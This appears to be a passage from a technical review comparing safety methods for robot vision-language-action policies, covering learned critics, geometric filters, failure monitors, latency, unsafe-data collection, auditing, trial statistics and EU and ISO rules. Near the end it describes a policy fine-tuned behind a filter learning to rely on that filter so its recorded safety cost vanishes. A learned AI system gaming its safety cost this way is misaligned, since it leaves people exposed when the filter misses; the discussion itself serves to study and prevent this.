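Freezing the backbone of SafeLoop's critic saves memory in training, but the robot still needs the entire 3-billion-parameter backbone to score an action. The backbone takes about 6 GB in 16-bit precision. π0.5 takes about 6.6 GB, so adding such a critic nearly doubles the memory for weights. SmolVLA takes only 0.9 GB, so the critic would be almost seven times as large as the policy it checks. A developer who chose SmolVLA to fit a cheap onboard computer would lose that advantage.

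Critics that reuse the policy's features avoid a second backbone. Park, Zhang and colleagues found that KNOWS, their attention-based filter, takes 0.8 milliseconds to read the target from π0.5's attention. But the filter also needs an object detector, depth images and a solver. The team ran the policy on one 96 GB graphics card and the filter and the simulator's rendering on another.

A critic's energy use also adds up over time. A critic that draws an extra 60 watts would use 0.48 kWh over an eight-hour shift. If each B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, ShieldVLA's arm training used roughly 192 kWh, as much as the critic would use in 400 shifts on one robot or four shifts on each of 100 robots. The electricity is cheap in both cases, but on a battery-powered robot that otherwise draws 300 watts, the critic would cut working time by a sixth.

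### Delay

| System | How often it checks | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLoop | About once a second, or every 20 control steps | Runs alongside the policy; no figure in milliseconds |
| KNOWS | 20 times a second | 49.3 ms per check |
| AEGIS | Filters each action, but identifies the obstacle only at the start | Identification is too slow for the control loop, according to Park and colleagues |
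| Exact-simulator lookahead | Every five control steps, or 0.25 s of movement | 5 to 8 s when it predicts that the first chunk is unsafe |
| Retrained policy | No separate check | No added time |

Bolla's lookahead filter can take 20 to 32 times as long as the movement it checks. If three of the 60 decisions in a 15-second episode triggered the full search, the arm would wait for 15 to 24 seconds in total. That is acceptable in a simulator, which can be paused, but on a real table the glass may move before the search finishes.

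The KNOWS filter takes 49.3 ms per step on average, including 19.3 ms for the object detector. At 20 steps a second each step has only 50 ms, so some steps probably run over. π0.5 needs 243 ms to compute each chunk, of which the robot executes eight steps. If the policy and filter ran one after the other, eight steps would take about 640 ms to compute but only 400 ms to execute, so the next chunk has to be ready before the current one ends. The policy also produces new attention only when it runs, about every 0.4 seconds, although the filter updates object positions at every step.

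An arm that moves at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm between checks one second apart, and 1.25 cm between checks at 20 per second. Computing delay and braking add to this. If a hazard appears just after a check, the arm can travel

$$d = v\,(T + L) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops, where $v$ is its speed, $T$ the time between checks, $L$ the computing delay and $a$ the braking deceleration. Suppose the arm brakes at 1 m/s². With a check every second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, $d$ is 33 cm. At KNOWS's rate, with a delay of 0.05 seconds, it is 5.6 cm. Neither is short enough for a glass 3 cm from the mug. If the arm slows to 5 cm/s near objects, the distances fall to 6.1 cm and 0.6 cm, so the fast filter could stop in time and the slow one still could not.

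SafeLoop compensates by forecasting collisions. In this example, its critic would have to flag a collision at least 1.45 seconds (29 control steps) ahead to cover the time between checks, the delay and the braking time. Its results suggest that this works when the scene is static, because the critic can then predict a collision from the arm's own motion. It can't predict a collision with a glass that someone pushes into the arm's path after the check. In Park, Zhang and colleagues' tests, the obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds, so a filter that decides once a second would check once or twice during the movement.

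A retrained policy also reacts slowly if the robot executes a whole chunk of actions before it takes a new image. Executing fewer actions from each chunk helps both designs react faster, but the policy must run more often.

### Where the unsafe examples come from

Both designs need examples of violations, and ordinary operation produces few. In Lou and colleagues' tests, 8.3% of π0.5's episodes contained a body-level hazard. For each task group, SafeDojo used 750 episodes that contained a collision. At an 8.3% rate, a team would have to run about 9,000 episodes to collect that many. On a real arm, at one minute per episode including the reset, this would take 150 hours and cause 750 collisions. Collecting 750 examples of a hazard that occurs once in a thousand episodes would take 750,000 episodes.

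Teams therefore provoke violations, usually in simulation.

| Method | Source of unsafe examples | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLoop | Episodes of the frozen policy, with extra samples from just before a hazard | Simulator rules; people for real video |
| SafeVLA | Practice in simulated houses built to provoke violations | Simulator rules |
| ShieldVLA | Simulated practice | One safe-or-unsafe label per episode, plus image scores |
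| SafeDojo | 750 simulated collision episodes per task group | Simulated contacts |
| KNOWS | None | None for safety; the detector needs labelled objects |

A critic can learn from a fixed set of recordings, while reinforcement learning in the style of SafeVLA or ShieldVLA needs new experience from the policy as it changes. ShieldVLA's arm run took 15 million steps, or at least 37,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. On one physical arm at 50 steps a second, the movement alone would take 83 hours. If one episode in ten ended in a collision, the arm would hit something at least 3,750 times. By comparison, Nakamura and colleagues spilled 150 bags of sweets to train their filter.

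SafeDojo narrows this gap because its policy trains in generated video, and the world model that generates the video needs only a fixed set of 1,500 simulated episodes per task group. This protects the robot hardware during training, but it relies on simulated collisions resembling real ones.

A team that must record violations on hardware can lower the speed and use plastic cups of cold water instead of glass ones. But the recordings then show how plastic cups behave, and glass may behave differently. Nakamura and colleagues' filter had similar trouble with stiffer bags, so a critic trained on these recordings needs to be tested with glass before anyone relies on it.

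More training doesn't necessarily give a safety critic more useful examples. Tayal and Nambi point out that their critic can learn the boundary of the safe set only in states the robot visits. As training makes the policy safer, the robot visits dangerous states less often. ShieldVLA stores past steps to keep dangerous examples available for longer, but it holds only 500,000 of the arm's 15 million steps. If it discards the oldest steps first, it will eventually lose the collisions from early training.

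### When a critic is the cheaper choice

A separate critic has the clearest advantage when one team runs several policies. Retraining five arm policies at 192 GPU-hours each would take 960 GPU-hours, while one critic might serve all five, as SafeLoop's did for three. A critic that uses a policy's internal features is harder to reuse because each policy has its own features, but refitting can be quick, as with KNOWS, where it took four episodes.

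Fine-tuning has the advantage when one policy runs on a thousand identical robots. The team trains once and copies the weights without adding to what each robot has to run, whereas a critic needs additional memory and power on every robot. This disadvantage mostly disappears if the robots already have spare computing capacity or if the critic is a small head on the policy's own features.

If a new hazard appears every month, that can again favour the critic. Retraining the arm policy each month would take 2,304 GPU-hours a year, or 12 days on eight GPUs, and each new version would need to be checked for lost skills. For SafeLoop, Lou and colleagues expect that a new hazard would require new labelled examples for the critic but no change to the decider, as long as the critic's four outputs keep their meaning. A toppling vase fits the existing object-level output. Detecting heat would require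 a new sensor, and adding a separate output for it would mean retraining the decider too.

The critic also saves less time when labeling takes most of it. If a person needs two minutes to find and mark the dangerous moment in a clip, 750 clips take 25 hours, and both designs need someone to record and check the accidents. Safely staging accidents with hot coffee near a child's hand could take longer than training either model.

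## Replacing, inspecting and certifying the parts

Teams have to maintain a safety method after they have built it. Developers release a new version of the policy, the owner buys a different arm, or the kitchen acquires a hazard that nobody labelled. The work that follows depends on the design:

| Change | Policy fine-tuned with safety costs | Critic that reads images and actions | Critic that reads the policy's features | Geometric filter |
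|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Repeat the safety training | Test on the new policy's episodes, refit if needed | Retrain | Keep the rule, retest the perception |
| New robot | Repeat the safety training with the new body | Collect episodes with the new body | Retrain with the new body | Enter new dimensions and limits, verify the emergency stop again |
| New hazard | Write a cost, build scenes that provoke it, retrain | Label examples, retrain the critic | Label examples, retrain the critic | Write a formula and find a way to measure its inputs |

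*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) gives training times for a robot hand that turns objects to a target pose. Making the task policy safer, for example with a larger penalty for drops, means retraining it, which takes 28 to 30 hours per object and 42 for a wine glass. Training a separate filter that adds a correction to the policy's action took 2.5 hours on one graphics card, plus 1.8 hours for a version that works from depth images. But the filter trains on top of one frozen policy and takes its proposed action as input, so replacing the policy probably means retraining the filter.

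### Moving a critic to a new policy

A failure-probability critic estimates the chance of failure if one particular policy continues from the current state. Suppose the gripper is heading for the glass from ten centimetres away, and the policy the critic was trained for swerves nine times out of ten. A correct critic gives this movement a risk of 0.1. If a new policy swerves only half the time, the true risk is 0.5, but the critic still returns 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets the arm continue. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic for the policy as restricted by the filter, so even changing the threshold changes the quantity the critic should estimate.

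A reachability value assumes the best possible response, so in theory it doesn't depend on the policy, but a learned value still depends on its training data. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a latent filter trained without trajectories from the policy it was meant to check produced erratic actions and more violations. A new policy may also reach states that no earlier policy visited, where the critic's score is largely a guess.

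In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a monitor transfers between policies, although for task failure rather than safety violations. One part of their monitor estimates from camera images whether the episode is going wrong, and another predicts how the proposed actions will change that estimate. Neither part uses the policy's internals. They trained the monitor and set its thresholds on episodes from one policy, then applied it to another without adjustment. Its score is the average of the share of failed episodes it flags, with less credit for late alarms, and the share of successful episodes without a false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

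| Policy being monitored | Score, monitor trained on the same policy | Score, monitor trained on the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.780 | 0.746 |
| OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.629 |

The monitor's score above 0.5 fell by 12% on π0 and 36% on OpenVLA. This transfer was fairly easy because both policies performed the same ten LIBERO tasks, and the researchers trained each monitor with the look-ahead that suited the target policy (ten steps for π0, one for OpenVLA). When they kept OpenVLA as the policy but tested the monitor on three tasks it had not trained on, it scored only 0.568, even with thresholds set on those tasks. New tasks may therefore lower a monitor's score more than a new policy does, though the two comparisons used different test episodes.

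A trained critic that reads one policy's features can't be reused with another policy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the SAFE detector receives 4,096 numbers from OpenVLA and 1,024 from π0, so a network built for one can't accept the other's input. π0 and π0.5 both supply 1,024 numbers, but nothing ensures that the numbers represent the same things. *SAFE* (2025) reports results on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, which supports reusing the method across policies but not reusing a trained detector.

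Refitting such a detector can take little effort. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of π0.5's internal activations, to estimate how far a task has progressed, and raises an alarm when the estimate departs from the expected course. The probes learn from demonstrations alone, so refitting them for a new policy version doesn't require recording new failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains a feature-based detector in simulation and resets its thresholds on physical episodes. This worked better than training on real data, which takes more effort. If the thresholds aren't reset when conditions change, a detector can warn late or not at all.

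Hand-written alarms need the same check. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested how well simple statistics of the motor commands separated failed episodes from successful ones for three small simulated policies. On one pushing task, jerk, a measure of how abruptly the commands change, had an AUROC of 0.88 for VQ-BeT, which picks movements from a learned vocabulary, but 0.41 for Diffusion Policy, which generates smooth movements from noise. If a team replaced VQ-BeT with Diffusion Policy, an alarm based on jerk would become no better than guessing. The rate of direction reversals in the commands separated failures from successes for all three policies, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.93. Gupta computed these statistics over whole episodes, so they don't establish how early an alarm would come.

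The clearest evidence for reuse comes from a filter with a fixed rule. The ATACOM layer of Tölle and colleagues kept the air-hockey robot within its constraints at every stage of the policy's further training, in effect across a series of policy updates. SafeLoop also cut hazards for three policies, but it trains the critic on episodes from the policy it will check, so the result supports reusing the method more than reusing one trained critic.

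### New bodies and new hazards

Many policies command the gripper's position and leave the joints to a controller. The same command can then be safe for one arm and unsafe for another whose elbow sticks out further. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the filter a representation of the robot's body as well as the scene, and trains one reachability value on four two-armed robots and five tasks. The filter reduced collisions on a fifth robot without any training on it.

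Zhong and colleagues oppose learning physical limits from pooled data. A model trained on a light and a heavy robot may predict a stopping distance between theirs for a third robot, and a wrong prediction causes a collision. Their geometric check uses a separate specification of each robot's shape, joint limits and braking distance. A new robot needs a new specification and a fresh verification of its emergency stop, but no training. They ran the whole system only on simulated LIBERO tasks, so this advantage is inferred from the design and was not tested on several robots.

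For a new hazard, someone first has to define what counts as a violation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing the set of forbidden states usually means redesigning or retraining the filter, although users may want different rules for the same task. The paper investigates filters that receive the rule in words. Such a filter might handle "keep liquids away from the laptop" without new labels if it has learned enough about similar rules.

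### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor may want to read the rule that the robot follows near the glass, see a record of each time the rule applied, or have evidence that the robot rarely breaks anything. The designs supply these to different degrees:

| Design | Stated rule | Record of interventions | Evidence of a low violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | Cost rules and a budget, used only in training | None, since nothing intervenes | Trials of the whole robot |
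| Learned critic | A threshold on a score | Time, proposed action, score, response | Trials of the whole robot, plus separate tests of the critic |
| Geometric filter | A formula | Time, proposed and corrected action, measured distance | Trials of the whole robot, plus separate tests of the perception |

SafeVLA's cost rules are short programs, so an auditor can check what the developers penalised. The policy's weights don't contain those rules in readable form, and the auditor could not tell from a log of the policy's movements which ones it changed for safety.

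Separate filters can log much more. At each decision, the system of Zhong and colleagues records the observation, all candidate chunks, the estimated risks and the outcome. Gupta's monitoring tool records the time, joint and size of every limit violation. But a long log is not necessarily informative. For one policy on a two-armed robot, the tool recorded 4,758 speed-limit violations in 50 episodes, but in Gupta's analysis these predicted task failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

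A team can test a learned safety critic even though it is an opaque network and nobody can tell from its weights why it scored a reach 0.8. The critic outputs a single number with a defined meaning, so the team can compare its scores with the known outcomes of thousands of recorded action chunks without moving the robot. They have no equivalent way to isolate the safety judgement inside a fine-tuned policy.

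Mathematical proofs about such networks are not yet possible. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), formal verification tools work only for small networks with few inputs. The paper's method therefore adds a small module, verifies only that, and leaves perception to the large model. Verification finds the inputs for which the module is guaranteed to meet the safety specification, so the team also learns where it might need a runtime filter. SafeLoop's decider, a small network with 49 inputs, might suit these tools. But a proof about the decider would cover only its response to a high risk estimate, not whether the critic, which has a 3-billion-parameter backbone, raises that estimate when the gripper nears the glass.

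A geometric filter is also only partly open to inspection. An auditor can read the inequality that keeps AEGIS's two ellipsoids apart, but an opaque vision-language model and object detector place the obstacle's ellipsoid. Zhong and colleagues stress that passing their geometric check does not certify physical safety. With the check and no learned ranking, the robot still collided in 4% of 600 simulated episodes, compared with 18% for the unaided policy. The remaining collisions presumably came from hazards that the check did not model or measure correctly.

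Robotics has a stricter arrangement called runtime assurance. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) defines it as pairing a high-performing but uncertified controller with a verified safety controller that takes over when safety conditions are at risk. A learned critic that triggers a rollback does not meet this definition unless someone verifies the rollback.

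### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a violation, the highest violation rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Lou and colleagues ran 384 trials per method. With no violations in that many trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.78%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a violation, or about 500 hours at one minute each. If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

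The formula assumes independent trials that represent the robot's actual work. The 384 episodes consist of 24 tasks with 16 random starts each, and starts of the same task resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $m = 16$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the 384 episodes count as only 96, and the bound becomes about 3.1%. If every start of a task had the same outcome, they would count as 24 and the bound would be 11.7%.

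A trial result applies only to the weights that were tested. After an update, a fine-tuned policy might start reaching from the left, for example, and the old trials can't rule that out, so a team that wants the same bound on the violation rate has to repeat them. A filter doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a policy proposes a harmful chunk in 5% of episodes and the filter misses 2% of those, so 0.1% of episodes contain a violation. If an update raises harmful proposals to 20% of episodes, and the filter misses 10% of them because they look unfamiliar, the violation rate becomes 2%, twenty times as high.

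With a separate filter, a team can bound the policy's rate of harmful proposals and the filter's miss rate in separate tests. If ordinary episodes show that the policy makes a harmful proposal in at most 10% of them, a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 requires the filter to miss at most 1 in 1,000. Testing that takes about 3,000 staged hazards, all caught, instead of 30,000 full trials. Because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence. After a policy update, the team could repeat only the ordinary episodes, provided the new policy's harmful proposals resemble the staged ones. The argument is weaker if the critic shares blind spots with the policy.

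### What standards and law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions such as the emergency stop and speed limits to reach a stated reliability, which manufacturers commonly assess using ISO 13849. That standard grades safety functions from performance level a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, the default in the previous edition of ISO 10218, means a probability between one in ten million and one in a million.

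Trials alone can't establish such a rate, since a bound of one in a million takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one robot. Manufacturers instead combine known failure rates of hardware parts with redundancy, self-checks and controlled software development. But a neural network can fail to detect a clear glass without any part being broken, and it may miss that glass every time. ISO 13849 gives no way to convert a network's test accuracy into a performance level. In effect, both standards favour using a separate, conventional safety function and making no safety claim for the learned policy. These functions mainly protect people, so a robot equipped with them could still knock over every glass. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover household robots.

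The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When such systems are built into a machine and ensure a safety function, the requirement covers only those systems. If a manufacturer relies on a learned critic for safety, the critic would need this assessment. If it relies on the fine-tuned policy, the whole policy might. A hand-written geometric rule would not fall into this category, though a learned perception system that supplies its input could. The wording leaves unclear whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. This is much easier with a separate filter that makes identifiable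 decisions.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product that needs independent assessment under listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one. Safety components include parts whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that moves a heavy arm could meet this definition even if its actions pass through a safety filter, so neither design has an inherent advantage under the act. High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A team that expects regular policy updates therefore has a reason to describe them in that assessment.

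In May 2026, Gupta expected the duties to apply by 2027, but the EU has since amended the act. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should check the amended text, particularly on machinery, because the definitions above come from the 2024 version.

### Where developers put safety

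Developers of robot foundation models describe different safety practices. In its 2025 reports on Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind describes training and testing the model's judgement of hazards, such as a soft toy on a hot stove, and expects each robot's low-level controllers to handle collision avoidance. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 report describes no collision-avoidance layer in its experiments, which ran without collision detection.

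Gupta inspected released code and found that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the policy's output to the motors without checking its range. π0's software transmits actions without validating them, and LeRobot, an open library for robot learning, has a limit check that developers can easily leave out. These are research releases, and many robots enforce joint and speed limits in their own controllers. A company that builds a product on them still has to add its own filter or safety training.

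Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for separate safety layers in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. Some of them work at Amazon and NVIDIA, but the paper gives their own position, not company policy. They write that training safety into the model improves its typical behaviour but doesn't set limits that it can't bypass at run time. They also criticise external filters that cover only one kind of harm. A collision filter can't recognise that handing someone a knife blade-first is dangerous, and a language model can recognise this but can't stop the arm in time. They therefore propose one layer that monitors perception, plans and movements, and another that can reject a plan or correct a movement, with parts that a team can verify and update independently. Their argument supports separate parts, but each extra part can also raise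 false alarms.

### Running a retrained policy behind a filter

A team can fine-tune the policy with safety costs and still put a filter behind it. The retrained policy should propose fewer harmful chunks, so the filter should miss fewer. The earlier critic catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly vetoes 7% of harmless ones. If fine-tuning cuts dangerous actions from 100 to 20 in every 10,000, the number missed falls from 5 to 1. But needless vetoes stay at about 700, and the share of vetoes that are justified falls from about one in eight to one in 38. To get fewer vetoes overall, the team has to loosen the threshold after fine-tuning. It should also train or recalibrate the critic on the retrained policy's episodes, because fine-tuning is a policy update.

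Fine-tuning with the filter already active carries a different risk, because the policy may learn to depend on the filter. If the filter blocks every harmful chunk, the simulator records no violations, so the average cost stays below the budget. The Lagrange multiplier then falls to zero, and the policy trains on reward alone. It may, for example, learn to rush towards the mug and rely on the filter to stop it in front of the glass. Such a policy could be more dangerous than the original when the filter is off or the critic misses the glass.

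Developers can prevent this by penalizing each veto as well as each violation, so that the policy learns not to propose the movement. The vetoes then need to be accurate, or the policy also learns to avoid harmless movements. Training on the proposed action, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do, is a partial remedy, but it gives the policy no reason to stop proposing a movement if the filter's correction happens to help with the task.

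In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a safety teacher corrects the policy while it runs, and the policy later learns from stored records of the teacher's proposals and the outcomes. In principle, the policy picks up some of the teacher's knowledge and needs fewer corrections. The evaluation uses VLA-Arena, a benchmark that measures both task success and cumulative safety cost.

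There is little evidence on combining safety training with a runtime filter. Zhang and colleagues, Tayal and Nambi, and the SafeDojo team report results for their retrained policies without a filter, while Lou and colleagues apply SafeLoop to policies without safety training. Li and colleagues list unified runtime safety architectures among the field's open problems. A team that uses both methods should test its robot with the filter on and off. If the retrained policy commits violations more often with the filter off than the original policy did, it has come to depend on the filter.
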